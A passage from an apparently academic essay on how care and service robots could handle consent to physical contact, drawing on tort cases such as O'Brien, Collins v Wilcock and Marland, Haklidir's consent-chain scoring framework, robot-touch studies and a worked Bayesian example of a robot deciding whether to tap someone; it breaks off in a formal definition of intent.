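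Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, proposes a framework for consent that passes along a chain of robots. Each robot interprets the instruction it receives, and later robots lose sight of the conditions and preferences that came with the original consent. Every interpretation may be reasonable while the end result goes beyond anything the person agreed to. Haklidir's consent record is a tuple, an ordered list of fields:

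```
C = ⟨H, A, S, T, E, P⟩
```

*H* is the person who consents, *A* the permitted types of action, *S* the permitted places or body regions, *T* the time window, and *E* the exclusions. *P* is 1 if robots may pass the consent on and 0 otherwise, and it stays 0 unless the person explicitly changes it. A second part of the framework logs each handover, and a third rates how hard each action would be to undo.

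The framework combines four numbers between 0 and 1 into a severity score, Γ:

```
Γ = α·irreversibility + β·delay + γ·chain length + λ·ambiguity
```

The four weights add up to 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, the robot has to go back to the person or to another human for confirmation. In Haklidir's worked case, a patient has agreed to "daily care assistance" from a robot nurse. Three hours later the nurse delegates medication to a pharmacy robot, which delegates the actual giving of it to a bedside robot. Haklidir compares this with moving a pillow:

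| | Weight | Oral medication | Moving a pillow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Delay (3 of at most 8 hours) | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Chain length (out of at most 5) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Ambiguity of the consent | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **Score** | | **0.495** | **0.215** |

The threshold is 0.45, so the bedside robot has to ask about the medication but may move the pillow.

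This result is fragile. Haklidir offers the weights as an illustration and says that real ones would require empirical work. If the weights for irreversibility and ambiguity are swapped, the medication scores 0.435 and the robot gives it without asking. With the original weights, the score also stays within the threshold if the pills arrive no more than 72 minutes after the patient's consent, even though the patient never agreed to take medication from a robot.

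The framework's own scope check catches the problem without the score, because the medication is not among the permitted actions. Nothing in the example suggests that the patient allowed delegation either, so the flag *P* should have blocked the first handover.

A weighted sum also treats consent as one risk among several, and it has no term for refusal. If the patient says "leave my pillow alone", moving the pillow still scores 0.215. The tuple has a field for exclusions, so a program could check it before calculating a score. A refusal, or a contact outside the limits of the record, should block the movement whatever the score. The score could then help decide when a consent that covers the contact has become stale enough to confirm again.

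Haklidir's measure of "scope creep" has a related weakness. It gives the proportion of the last robot's permitted actions that lie outside the original consent. If 1 action in 20 lies outside, the scope creep is only 0.05, even if that action is washing the patient's genitals.

One of Haklidir's rules does override the score. Actions that nobody can undo always require fresh consent from a human, and Haklidir's examples include surgical incisions, throwing things away and physical contact with a vulnerable person. The rule would cover nearly all the work of a robot that washes elderly people. If the robot had to ask before each stroke of the cloth, Ruth would soon be saying yes without listening. Haklidir calls this consent fatigue and warns that it reduces consent to a formality. Asking once for each body region seems a reasonable compromise, though only trials with patients could show whether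 it is.

The framework doesn't yet model withdrawal, and Haklidir describes sending a halt signal through a chain of robots in real time as an open engineering problem. Part of the solution is to keep a single live record that each robot checks immediately before contact, instead of giving each robot its own copy. The robot that hears "stop" should obey at once and update the record afterwards. If a robot loses its connection, it should treat consent as unknown. In a building with poor wireless coverage, some people will therefore have to wait for help they have already accepted.

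### What the person understands

Hall (2024) explains that the new Restatement on medical malpractice bases liability on the provider's reasonable efforts to convey an adequate understanding, because what the patient actually understood is not a practical test. A robot could meet a similar standard by giving a clear explanation and logging it. In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, Frischmann and Rajtmajer propose a stricter standard for privacy law, requiring whoever designs a consent mechanism to produce reliable evidence of actual consent, which they define by the person's intent and understanding. A robot could gather some evidence by asking Ruth where it is going to wash her and comparing her answer with the record.

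Berzuk and colleagues doubt that giving a person information is enough for informed consent when a robot behaves socially. They identify two requirements, "congruence" and autonomy. Congruence means that the robot's appearance matches its abilities and that the person understands the interaction correctly. Autonomy means that the robot's design doesn't steer or restrict the person's choice. Social robots make both hard to achieve, because faces, voices and lifelike movement trigger reactions that people have from infancy. According to Berzuk and colleagues, knowing that the robot is a machine doesn't stop these reactions.

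In one of their examples, a robot closes its eyes to signal that it isn't watching, but cameras elsewhere on its body keep recording. Ruth might agree to undress for a wash in front of such a robot because she believes it isn't watching. Her mistake would be about who can see her rather than about the touch, so it might undermine her consent to the filming but not her consent to the washing. A designer can avoid the question by having the eyes close only when every camera is off. A robot that needs its cameras to wash her safely should keep its eyes open.

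Berzuk and colleagues don't go so far as to rule out consent to any robot with a face, which would be too strong a conclusion. They advise designers to be as open as possible about the deception and to confine it to matters with little bearing on the person's decision. A friendly smile probably passes this test. Ruth doesn't need to know how the robot works, but she needs to know where it will touch her, who can watch, and that it will stop when she tells it to.

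Showing a person where the robot will touch her may work better than telling her. *Mirror Skin* (Wagmann, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a design for a display that covers the robot's body. If the robot is about to touch someone's shoulder with its hand, a live, outlined image of that shoulder appears on the hand, as if in a mirror. A small portrait shows whether the robot or the person is supposed to start the touch.

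Wagmann and colleagues tested the idea in virtual reality with 12 people aged 22 to 31. Each saw 72 signals and had to work out, as fast as possible, who would touch whom and on which part of the arm. The robot signalled with gestures and gaze, with the mirror image while it stood still, or with the mirror image while it moved:

| Signal | Correct answers | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Gestures and gaze | 81.93% | 5.12 s |
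| Mirror image, robot still | 96.86% | 2.29 s |
| Mirror image, robot moving | 94.10% | 2.93 s |

Both versions of the mirror were significantly faster and more accurate than gestures. All the participants said that gestures alone made it hard to tell which of the neighbouring parts of the arm the robot meant to touch. That confusion matters for consent, since someone may accept a hand on her forearm but not on her upper arm. Ten of the 12 participants preferred one of the mirror versions, although several found gestures more natural.

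For Ruth, the results are encouraging but not conclusive. The robot was virtual and always stopped before contact, and the experimenters had explained the display beforehand. Nobody in the study was old or had poor eyesight. Even these young adults needed more than 2 seconds to read the image, so a real robot would have to hold still for considerably longer to give Ruth time to object. The robot's moving arm can also hide the image. If she sees the image and says nothing, she has not expressed consent, so the robot would have to rely on apparent consent.

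### Dementia and consent given by someone else

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, an adult is presumed to have capacity. Capacity is assessed separately for each decision, by whether the person can understand the relevant information, retain it for long enough, weigh it and communicate a choice. A woman with dementia may be unable to decide about an operation but able to decide whether she wants her hair washed. Sarathy and colleagues write that the law deems children, intoxicated people and people with mental disorders to lack the capacity to consent, which is too blunt a rule for a robot.

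A single "has capacity" field would be wrong for many residents. The designer could store an assessment for each kind of decision, with the clinician's name and a review date. The robot should not make the assessment itself, but it can notice reasons to request a new one. For example, if Ruth agrees to a wash but, when the robot asks her what is about to happen, says that her sister is coming to tea, the robot should call a carer.

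Memory loss causes a further difficulty. Suppose Ruth now has dementia, says yes at 7:29 and has forgotten by 7:40, when the robot's hand on her back frightens her. Every field in the record still matches, so the program returns "yes". Simons prefers to treat actual consent as a decision to permit the contact rather than a passing attitude, but that leaves it unclear whether a decision still counts once the person has forgotten making it. The robot should treat her fright as a withdrawal and explain itself again. Shorter time windows and a reminder before each new body region would help. The mirror display might not, because some people with dementia no longer recognise their own reflection.

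If a person lacks capacity, somebody else may have legal authority to consent for her. The American Law Institute calls this "substitute" consent and treats it as sufficient to preclude liability. In the record, "given by" would name Ruth's daughter instead of Ruth and link to the document that gives the daughter authority. The robot could check that the document is current and covers personal care, since authority over Ruth's money does not extend to her body. It could not check whether the daughter is choosing what is good for Ruth or what is convenient. Haklidir's framework has the same limitation. It assumes that the person gave the first consent freely and cannot detect coercion, which he notes is a particular concern in the care of the elderly.

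The hardest case is when Ruth's daughter consents to her being washed but Ruth pushes the cloth away. Ruth's refusal may have no legal effect if she lacks capacity for this decision, and leaving her unwashed for days could damage her skin. But if the daughter's consent overrode every objection, the robot would be washing Ruth by force while she struggled. A cautious design would accept the daughter's substitute consent but withdraw the robot's permission if Ruth resisted. A human carer would then decide whether to coax her, wait until the afternoon or go ahead. The robot's log should record Ruth's objection even if her daughter had consented in writing.

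## Inferring consent that nobody has expressed

Ruth's robot has a record to check. A robot in a hospital corridor passes hundreds of people who have never told it anything about touching, although people tap, nudge and steady one another all day without asking. Lawyers often put this down to "implied consent", the phrase that the American Law Institute considers "highly ambiguous". A robot would have to test each of the rules behind it separately:

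| Rule | When it permits the contact | Does an objection defeat it? | Evidence a robot would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred actual consent | the person is willing, and her conduct shows it | yes | what she did, and what such conduct normally means there |
| Apparent consent | the actor reasonably believes she is willing, even if she is not | yes | the same, plus any sign of reluctance |
| Presumed consent | the actor knows she has not consented, but has good reason to go ahead and none to expect a refusal | yes | why nobody asked her, local custom, earlier objections |
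| Everyday-contact exception | people generally accept such contact in daily life | usually, but perhaps not for a trivial bump in a crowd | the kind of touch, the crowding, the number of touches |
| Emergency doctrine | someone must act at once to protect her life or health | yes, if she refused this kind of help | the size of the danger and the time left |

### The raised arm

A patient who comes in for her annual check-up doesn't need to tell the nurse that he or she may take her blood pressure. Simons calls her willingness "inferred" actual consent. He contrasts her with a recent immigrant who has never seen a doctor, doesn't know that an examination involves touching, and strongly objects to being touched. The immigrant isn't willing, but a nurse who could not have known this may rely on apparent consent. To separate the two cases, Simons imagines giving each patient a truth serum afterwards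 and asking whether she was willing at the time.

A robot cannot tell the two patients apart, because both hold out an arm in the same way. It doesn't need to distinguish them before the touch, since either kind of consent is enough. The difference matters afterwards because, on Simons's account, the second patient has been wronged even though she cannot recover damages. A hospital that counts only unlawful touches as errors will never learn that she was wronged.

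The best-known case on apparent consent is *O'Brien v. Cunard S.S. Co.*, decided by the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts in 1891. Mary O'Brien was sailing from Queenstown, Ireland, to Boston, where immigrants without a certificate of protection against smallpox faced quarantine or vaccination by the port physician. About 200 women lined up below deck and passed before the ship's surgeon. He found no vaccination mark on O'Brien's arm and told her she should be vaccinated. She answered that she had been vaccinated before and it had left no mark. She then held up her arm, he vaccinated her, and she used his certificate at quarantine.

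O'Brien sued for assault and lost. The court held that if her behaviour indicated consent, the surgeon was justified "whatever her unexpressed feelings may have been", and that he could judge her consent only by her "overt acts".

A camera could easily detect the raised arm, but people may also raise an arm to call a nurse or shield their face. O'Brien's gesture got its meaning from the line of women, the notices posted around the ship in several languages, and the vaccinations she had watched from about 15 feet away. A robot would need to know what the line was for and whether O'Brien could see what happened at the front of it.

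The court gave little weight to O'Brien's remark about her earlier vaccination, which could have meant "so I don't need this". A robot that hears something similar should change its answer from "yes" to "unknown" and ask. The threat of quarantine is also troubling, since a woman who expects to be detained if she refuses may hold up her arm without feeling she has a choice.

Some courts accept apparent consent only if the actor's belief rests on the other person's own words or conduct. Most courts that have considered this requirement reject it, and Simons agrees. In his example, Dana arrives at a dark, crowded party and hugs a stranger she mistakes for her wife, who has the same height and hair colour and a similar green dress. Dana is not liable if her mistake was reasonable. Simons argues that dropping the requirement protects people who are not at fault and makes ordinary social life easier.

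The narrower rule seems better for a robot. A face-recognition system that confuses Ruth with her sister could make Dana's mistake every morning, and the robot can prevent it by asking for a name. Simons himself notes that apparent consent includes a duty to take reasonable steps to find out whether the person consents.

### Guessing what someone would say

Two acquaintances are camping, and one falls asleep by the fire. As it burns down she starts to shiver, and the other lays a sleeping bag over her. He knows she has not consented, because she is asleep. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote that hypothetical consent "is no consent at all". Simons thinks it has a place in tort law, under the name of presumed consent, and that the man is not liable.

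In Simons's account, consent can be presumed only if the actor has no reason to believe that the person would have refused and is justified in going ahead without asking. A minor contact can qualify if it is for the person's benefit. It can also qualify if it is for the actor's benefit and is customary in the community, such as a tap on the shoulder in a cinema. The case for presuming consent is stronger if the person can easily object.

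The requirement of a justification means that a robot has to ask a patient before combing her hair if she is awake and able to answer. This holds even if a company has trained a model on thousands of patients and can predict with high accuracy which of them would agree. Simons rejects inferring consent from such predictions for doctors and nurses, who could otherwise treat people based on what typical patients like.

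That leaves a robot with fairly few uses for presumed consent. If Ruth is asleep and her blanket has slipped to the floor, the robot may put it back, unless she has said that she hates anyone near her bed at night. Simons also considers a case in which a train passenger sleeps through a shout that her stop is coming, so a fellow passenger shakes her shoulder. A robot could likewise always speak before it touches someone.

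The philosopher David Enoch argues that some hypothetical refusals matter more than others. If an unconscious patient would refuse a blood transfusion because he is a Christian Scientist, the refusal expresses a deep commitment. If he would refuse merely because he is afraid of needles, Enoch finds it much less troubling to give him the blood. Simons sees some force in this but thinks the law should respect both refusals equally if the evidence for them is adequate. His view is much easier to program, because the robot only has to store the refusal, not rank people's reasons.

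Asking permission immediately beforehand can spoil a few kinds of contact, such as a tickle between close friends. Simons would therefore excuse a brief tickle without permission, unless the person tickling knows or should know that her friend would object. Few of a robot's tasks depend on surprise, so this exception gives it little justification for touching someone without asking.

### Everyday contact and restraint

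In the English case *Collins v Wilcock* (1984), a policewoman took hold of a woman's arm to stop her walking away, without arresting her, and the woman scratched the officer. The court quashed the woman's conviction for assaulting the officer because holding her arm was itself a battery. Robert Goff, who as Lord Goff later gave the judgment on rescuing people from vehicles, explained when touching someone is a battery. Mrs Justice Steyn quoted him at length in the High Court case *Kevin Marland v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2023).

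Goff began from the principle that any touch, however slight, may be a battery. He then made a broad exception for contact that is "generally acceptable in the ordinary conduct of daily life". The exception covers jostling in a supermarket or an underground station, a slap on the back at a party, within reason, and a touch to get someone's attention that is no greater than necessary. It does not cover physical restraint. It may not cover persistent tapping either, although Goff would allow someone who is lost or distressed to touch a person a second time, or possibly more.

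This exception is easier to test with a robot's sensors than most of the law of consent. A robot can record whether its gripper closed around a person's arm, whether it blocked her path, and how many times it has tapped her. A cautious rule might allow one tap with an open hand, a second only for something urgent, and no gripping.

Goff thought it artificial to explain everyday contact by implied consent, because babies and some people with mental disorders cannot consent to anything. In *R v Gee* (2016), the Supreme Court of Queensland dealt with a father accused of assaulting his four-month-old child. Queensland's criminal code defines assault as touching without consent, so read literally, it makes every nappy change an assault. The judge proposed to tell the jury to convict only if the father's acts went beyond what people generally accept in everyday life, taking into account his relationship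 with the child. He could not add an exception to the code, so he explained the result as consent implied by law or authorisation by the community. A programmer isn't bound by Queensland's code and can follow Goff by treating everyday contact separately from consent.

Kevin Marland's case shows where the exception ends. One evening in August 2021, he found his partner very drunk and walking along a busy road. She had earlier sent messages criticising him for leaving her to walk home alone. He grabbed her by both shoulders and moved her towards his car, about six feet away, although he knew she didn't want to go. When he let go, she fell. Magistrates convicted him of "assault by beating", which is an English name for battery, and gave him a conditional discharge.

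The High Court of Justice dismissed Marland's appeal. His lawyer relied on *McMillan*, a 2008 case in which a police officer lawfully took a drunk woman's arm to steady her on steep garden steps. But that officer had not acted against the woman's will. Marland knew that his partner did not consent, so the court held that no question of implied consent arose. He had also restrained her, which is more than trivial contact. Steyn accepted that someone might lawfully override a refusal to stop a person jumping from a high building, probably in defence of that person, but Marland was not protecting his partner from a danger such as oncoming traffic.

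A care robot that finds a confused resident in a car park at night could be in much the same position. It might have a recorded request from that afternoon to bring her home, and good reason to think she would be safer indoors. If she now says no, the robot cannot rely on implied consent to take her by the shoulders. It can walk beside her, light the path and call a carer.

The definition of battery in the formula used for the shoulder tap clears any contact for which "Everyday" is true. After *Marland*, that predicate needs conditions of its own:

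```
Everyday = AcceptedInDailyLife ∧ ¬Restraint
           ∧ ( ¬Refused ∨ (Trivial ∧ Unavoidable) )
```

The final bracket allows for contact such as brushing past someone in a packed lift. A designer who wants a stricter robot can delete the bracket.

Marland also argued that he believed he had implied consent. English criminal law judges a defendant on the facts as he honestly believed them to be, even if the belief was unreasonable. That did not help Marland, who knew of the refusal. It would be a poor rule for a robot, because the nearest thing a robot has to an honest belief is its software's output, so the rule would excuse every error a bad detector makes. American tort law requires a reasonable belief. In an example from Simons, Boris is liable for continuing to kiss his date despite her repeated protests, even though he honestly thinks they are insincere.

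### Consent over an objection

Sarathy and colleagues include "constructive" consent in their guide for robot designers, and warn that it is controversial. In their example, a driver reaches the scene of an accident and a police officer orders him to wait in his car. He demands to turn round and leave, but she refuses because she fears for people's safety. She is not liable for false imprisonment, on the theory that a reasonable person would consent, even though this driver does not.

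For battery, Simons gives the example of a crowded bus. Tony gets on and loudly tells everyone not to touch him. The driver asks passengers to move to the back, and Ben squeezes past, brushing against Tony. A 2017 draft of the Restatement would protect Ben if a reasonable person would consent, the contact is trivial, and the social benefit of going ahead without consent substantially outweighs the intrusion. A hard shove would not meet the first two conditions.

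By 2019 the American Law Institute's drafters had dropped this category and instead covered minor, socially justifiable contacts in a comment on the definition of battery. The law professor Scott Hershovitz had argued for a similar view of ordinary touching. He wrote that someone standing on a street corner has not given a stranger permission to tap her, and that the stranger doesn't need it because custom alone allows the tap. Simons doesn't go quite so far, since a bus passenger does choose to travel in a crowd.

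A variable called `constructive_consent` would be as risky as one called `implied_consent`, since another programmer might later use it to authorise something much worse than brushing against someone in the aisle. The robot also needs this exception less than Ben does, because it can usually stay by the door or wait for the next bus.

### Emergencies

Simons describes a pedestrian who stops in the middle of a street to read a text message from a possible employer. Another man sees that a car is about to hit the pedestrian and tackles him, breaking his arm. The emergency doctrine protects the rescuer, and the same conditions would let a robot pull a worker back from a forklift. The 2017 draft makes two of these conditions more precise. The danger must be to the other person's life or health, and the rescuer must reasonably believe that he has to act before he could practicably obtain consent.

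A robot can estimate whether there is time to ask. Assume that calling out and waiting for a reaction takes 3 seconds, and pulling the person back takes 1. A car 60 metres away at 10 metres per second arrives in 6 seconds, so the robot should shout first and can still pull if the person doesn't react. At 30 metres the car arrives in 3 seconds, which is too soon to do both, so the robot has to choose between shouting and pulling.

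If the designer measures how long the robot itself takes to ask, a robot with slow speech software would run out of time to ask sooner, and so would be allowed to grab people more often. The designer should instead use the time a competent person would need to ask, and treat slow speech as a fault to repair.

Another of Simons's examples superficially resembles *Marland*. Police reasonably believe that a man with a gun is threatening his wife in their home. She answers the door but is too drunk to understand their explanation, and when the husband appears, they carry her to a police car. The doctrine protects the police because she faces an immediate threat and cannot understand the question, whereas Marland's partner understood well enough to refuse and no car was about to hit her. A robot therefore cannot identify an emergency just by detecting that someone is drunk and near a road.

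### Silence and freezing

A taxi driver takes an unusual route through a part of town that his passenger associates with a past trauma, and she says nothing. Sarathy and colleagues call this reluctant consent. They think the driver might defend himself in court by pointing to apparent consent, but that he should notice if she closes her eyes or turns away from the window, and look for another route. They conclude that the law alone sets too low a standard for a social robot.

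*Control Without Control* (2026) reports that researchers have explored gaze, heart rate and wincing as signals for adjusting what an assistive robot does. A robot washing someone could pause when she winces, but it should not treat the absence of a wince as agreement. A person who freezes in fear does not pull away, push back or say "stop", so a force sensor may not distinguish her from someone who is relaxed. If a company trains a consent detector on recordings in which "no resistance" is labelled "willing", the detector will learn to classify people who freeze in fear as willing.

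In an English case of 1850, Chief Justice Wilde distinguished consent from a lack of resistance, remarking that children at the dentist "make no resistance; but they are not consenting parties". Simons points out that a person who laughs while someone tickles her may not be consenting either, so a robot that relies on a smile detector could wrongly infer that she is.

Silence sometimes shows consent. Simons borrows the example of a board meeting whose chair proposes to meet again next Thursday and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, everyone has agreed. This works because the members heard the question, know what silence means and can object without risk. If a robot used the same method and announced "I will now lift your arm unless you say no", it would record consent every time from a patient who is deaf, half asleep or unable to speak after a stroke, whether or not the patient agreed.

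Affirmative-consent rules require a clear expression of willingness, in words or conduct. Their usual slogan is "only yes means yes", and the debate about them concerns sex. In Simons's example, E and F are on a first date, and E asks whether F is willing to have intercourse. F inwardly objects but says nothing and stays passive, and E goes ahead. In a jurisdiction with an affirmative-consent rule, E cannot rely on apparent consent.

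E could still argue that F was willing, since actual consent does not have to be communicated. Simons concludes that a jurisdiction that wants the rule to work must also change its definition of actual consent. A program could have the same gap. If a missing "yes" makes apparent consent false but a separate classifier can still set actual consent to true, the robot may touch someone who never answered. A program that requires a "yes" should therefore not accept a prediction in its place.

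Members of the American Law Institute rejected an affirmative-consent standard for a model criminal law on sexual assault, partly because they feared it would criminalise too much. Simons thinks such concerns may be weaker in tort law, and reports finding no tort case that decides which rule applies. A designer who already requires a "yes" for intimate washing could extend the requirement to restraint, undressing and anything the person cannot easily escape.

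Requiring expressed consent would make no sense for a tap on the shoulder. People use the tap to get the attention of someone who isn't looking, so that person has had no chance to say yes.

### The tap in numbers

Suppose the robot in the corridor has a detector that uses posture, gaze and the situation to guess whether a person would accept a tap. It passes 95 per cent of willing people and wrongly passes 10 per cent of unwilling ones. The designer decides that an unwanted touch is 20 times as bad as missing a welcome one. If *p* is the probability that the person is willing, the robot should tap when the expected cost of tapping is lower than that of holding back:

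```
20·(1 − p)  <  p        so   p > 20/21 ≈ 95.2%

p = 0.95·w / ( 0.95·w + 0.10·(1 − w) )
```

The second line is Bayes' rule for someone who has passed the detector, where *w* is the proportion of willing people in that place. Suppose the robot meets 200 people a day in each of two hospitals:

| | 90% willing | 50% willing |
|---|---|---|
| Willing people | 180 | 100 |
| Unwilling people | 20 | 100 |
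| Willing people who pass | 171 | 95 |
| Unwilling people who pass | 2 | 10 |
| Probability that someone who passes is willing | 98.8% | 90.5% |
| Cost of tapping everyone who passes | 2 × 20 + 9 = 49 | 10 × 20 + 5 = 205 |
| Cost of tapping nobody | 180 | 100 |

The robot may tap passers-by in the first hospital but must speak to them in the second, even though both use the same detector. Tapping becomes permissible when about 68 per cent of people are willing to be tapped. A vendor who advertises only the detector's accuracy therefore hasn't given the hospital enough information to decide whether its robot may tap people.

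Even in the first hospital, the robot touches 2 people a day who don't want to be touched, or about 730 a year. Some of these touches may be lawful, because a belief that is right 98.8 per cent of the time could well be reasonable for a tap. But the law sets no percentage, and a robot would need to be right far more often for a more serious contact.

The ratio of 20 is the designer's choice. If it were above about 85, the robot would have to stop tapping in the first hospital too. The calculation also assumes that the robot must either tap or give up, but it can usually say "excuse me" instead. At 98.8 per cent, the expected harm of a tap equals that of 0.23 missed touches. If asking does less harm than that and gets a truthful answer, it is better than tapping, even where nine people in ten are willing. Asking is almost certainly better when someone has dropped her keys.

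An average of 90 per cent can include a group who are much less willing. If 40 of the 200 people are patients on a ward where only 60 per cent would accept a tap, and 97.5 per cent of the other 160 would, the overall figure is still 90 per cent. But a ward patient who passes the detector has only a 93.4 per cent chance of being willing, which is below the threshold. The ward patients make up a fifth of the people and receive 1.6 of the 2 unwanted touches each day. If the robot speaks to them instead of tapping them, the daily total falls to 0.4.

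Running the detector twice would help only if its errors were independent. In the second hospital, another independent pass would raise the probability from 90.5 to 98.9 per cent. But someone who smiles when she is nervous will probably smile both times, so the detector would probably make the same error twice.

None of this arithmetic applies to someone whose objection the robot has on record.

### Whether customs about human touch cover robots

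Goff's exception covers contact that people generally accept, and they came to accept it from other people. None of the decisions discussed here concerns a tap from a machine. Sarathy and colleagues add that what counts as presumed consent in one culture may not in another.

The most relevant recent experiment involved walking. Leven, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance by a Humanoid Robot*, had a robot guide 24 people aged 68 to 88 along a 10-metre path in a hospital. Each of them walked without contact, holding the robot's wrist, linking arms with it, and resting a forearm on its forearm:

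| | Overall rating (out of 10) | Comfort of the contact (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | 8.62 | – |
| Holding the wrist | 8.46 | 4.54 |
| Linking arms | 7.42 | 3.50 |
| Forearm on forearm | 8.92 | 4.54 |

People accepted the contact well, but the form of contact mattered more than whether there was contact at all. Linking arms, a familiar gesture between friends, ranked last on every question. Relative to sitting still, skin-conductance responses, one measure of stress, were larger for both linking arms and forearm contact than for no contact. Forearm contact was the best-liked form, so a robot that relied on skin sensors might have misread this sign of stress as reluctance.

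In this study, too, the robot invited people to touch it. It held out its arm, said "Please put your arm on mine" and waited, while an experimenter steered it from behind. The participants were healthy volunteers, and more than half had dealt with robots before. Leven and colleagues mention an earlier study in a nursing home in which only one of four residents chose to touch the robot. They also cite an experiment in which a robot's touch reduced people's stress during a scary film, whether or not they had already got to know the robot.

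A human gesture may not carry its usual meaning when a robot makes it. *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction*, a review, describes a study in which the humanoid robot Pepper held out a hand or opened its arms. The movements alone didn't get people to touch it. When Pepper added "Let me shake your hand" or "Let me give you a hug", many more people responded. If people don't recognise a robot's outstretched hand as an invitation, a designer can't assume that they will recognise its tap as a polite request for attention.

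The purpose of a touch also seems to matter. Mazursky, DeVoe and Sebo (2022) surveyed 163 people online about a robot caregiver and found that they preferred touch that performs a task to touch meant to comfort. In *Propensity to trust shapes perceptions of comforting touch*, 152 people looked at comics in which one character touched another who was sad. The gap between their views of humans and robots was smaller among people who tend to trust technology. If only those people accept a robot's comforting touch, it is not yet a generally accepted custom.

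Few studies separate the effect of a touch from the effect of knowing who or what is touching. In *Social Acceptability of Touch*, Richard, Pelachaud and Thouvenin present a virtual reality experiment designed to do this. Participants will believe that their partner is either a person or an autonomous program, while the partner's behaviour stays the same. So far the team has run only a pilot with five people and a human actor. The actor's light touches on the forearm seemed appropriate at emotional moments and less so at neutral ones. They also cite evidence that a touch from a virtual agent makes people more willing to accept its advice. If a robot taps someone and then asks whether she minds, the tap itself may therefore make her more likely to say she doesn't.

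The calculation for the tap requires the proportion of people who are willing to be tapped, which these experiments don't supply. People who strongly dislike the idea of a robot touching them are unlikely to volunteer, so the volunteers' reactions probably overstate acceptance in a corridor. A figure from taps between humans would be no better. A hospital could collect its own figure by having the robot ask aloud and counting how many people agree, although some of them would still object to being touched from behind.

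## Deciding what the robot intended

When a robot taps someone on the shoulder, the purpose of the movement is to touch them. Many other contacts will happen while a robot is doing something else, such as clearing a table, and whether those contacts can be battery depends on intent.

Battery needs an intent requirement because the tort is strict in other respects. A person can win at least nominal damages for an offensive touch that did not injure her. Without it, a passenger who stumbled against a stranger on a bus could owe the stranger money. The ALI Adviser explains that nobody can commit battery through simple inadvertence.

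### Purpose and substantial certainty

Under the Restatement's general definition, a person intends a result if they act with the purpose of causing it or know that it is substantially certain to follow. CALI's *Intent*, a chapter of a torts casebook, reprints this definition. Simons and Cardi give the example of a man who locks a room to keep one person out, knowing that someone else is inside. He is liable for false imprisonment even though he does not want to confine her.

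Purpose covers means as well as ends. In *Villa v. Derouen*, a 1993 case from Louisiana, a welder named Derouen pointed a cutting torch at a coworker's groin and released gas, which ignited and burned the coworker. Derouen testified that he only wanted the man's attention and did not mean for him to feel anything. A jury found no intentional tort, but the appeal court reversed the verdict. The coworker was welding with his hood down where it was loud, so the gas could get his attention only if he felt it.

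The usual authority on knowledge is *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), decided by the Supreme Court of Washington. The trial judge accepted a boy's account that he had moved a lawn chair to sit in it himself, noticed that Ruth Garratt was about to sit down, and tried to push it back under her in time. The judge found that the boy had not acted with the purpose of injuring her or playing a prank, and dismissed the case. The Supreme Court sent it back because the boy would still be liable, despite his age and lack of malice, if he had known with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been.

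The court also quoted a lower limit on intent from the first Restatement. Someone who realises that an act carries a "very grave risk" of contact may be negligent or even reckless, but does not intend the contact. The court gave no percentage for either phrase.

Suppose a robot standing in a corridor predicts, with near certainty, that a man reading his phone will walk into it. According to Simons and Cardi, the new Restatement does not recognise battery by omission, partly because a teacher who failed to stop one pupil attacking another could otherwise be liable for battery. The robot therefore commits no battery by standing still, but a sensible designer would have it beep to warn the man.

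Intent can also transfer from the intended target to someone else. If someone tries to grab one visitor unlawfully and catches a second who steps in between, the intent towards the first counts as intent towards the second. CALI says this stops a defendant from escaping liability through bad aim. A robot's intent predicate should therefore cover contact with any person, not just the one it was reaching for.

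### A friendly hug

Suppose a man greets a new colleague with a long, tight hug. He means to make her feel welcome, but she hates it, and a jury finds it offensive. Under the single-intent rule he has committed battery, because he intended the contact and it was offensive. Under the dual-intent rule he has not, because he neither meant to offend her nor knew that he would.

John Goldberg, Anthony Sebok and Benjamin Zipursky offer another reading, which Zipursky explained in a 2013 review for Jotwell, a website where law professors recommend recent scholarship. On their account, the actor must intend a contact, the intended contact must be of a harmful or offensive type, and the act must cause a harmful or offensive contact. The man's opinion of his hug then doesn't matter. The result depends on whether the law classes a long, tight hug from a near-stranger as an offensive type of contact.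 It probably does, since Zipursky counts caressing a stranger as one. The law probably wouldn't class the same hug between old friends as offensive.

| | Single intent | Dual intent | Type of contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welcoming hug that offends a new colleague | battery | no battery | battery, if such hugs are an offensive type |
| Gentle tap on a classmate's shoulder that causes a severe reaction | battery | no battery | no battery |
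| Kick in a classroom, with no wish to hurt or offend | battery | no battery | battery |

In *Vosburg v. Putney*, an 1891 Wisconsin case, the court held a schoolboy liable for an injury he had not foreseen, because his kick was itself unlawful. Zipursky relies on the case for his reading.

Moore contrasts a 2005 Utah decision, which required only an intent to make contact, with *Spivey v. Battaglia*, a 1972 Florida decision, which required an intent to harm. In *Spivey*, a man hugged a shy coworker to tease her and pulled her head towards him, and the injury left one side of her face paralysed. The Florida court did not treat that result as substantially certain.

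Moore prefers dual intent. Zipursky replies that a comment in the 1965 Restatement rules this out, because it makes an actor liable even if he honestly but wrongly believed the other person had consented. Under the American Law Institute's 2015 draft, a practical joker is also liable even if he foolishly expects his victim to be amused. Simons and Cardi adopted single intent in their drafts.

Dual intent would make a poor design rule. Like the 2019 draft's rule on unusually sensitive people, it would allow almost every touch unless the robot's records make offence nearly certain. Single intent fits the formula for battery better because the formula has separate predicates for harm and offence. But a robot can't wait to see whether a contact proves offensive. It has to judge the type of contact it is planning, such as a hand closing round a stranger's upper arm, and Zipursky's reading is useful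 for that.

### Three formal definitions

An early formal account is Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. It uses structural causal models, as the formal definitions of harm do, but the utility *U* now belongs to the agent and not to the person it might touch. Suppose the agent chose action *a*, and *a′* is one of a set of alternatives that the modeller considers relevant:

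```
Intends to influence O:
    for some set of variables Y that includes O,
    E[U(a)]  ≤  E[U(a′), with Y fixed at the values a gives it]
    and no smaller set would do

Intends to bring about O = o:
    it intends to influence O,
    a can lead to o,
    and a can lead to no better value of O
```

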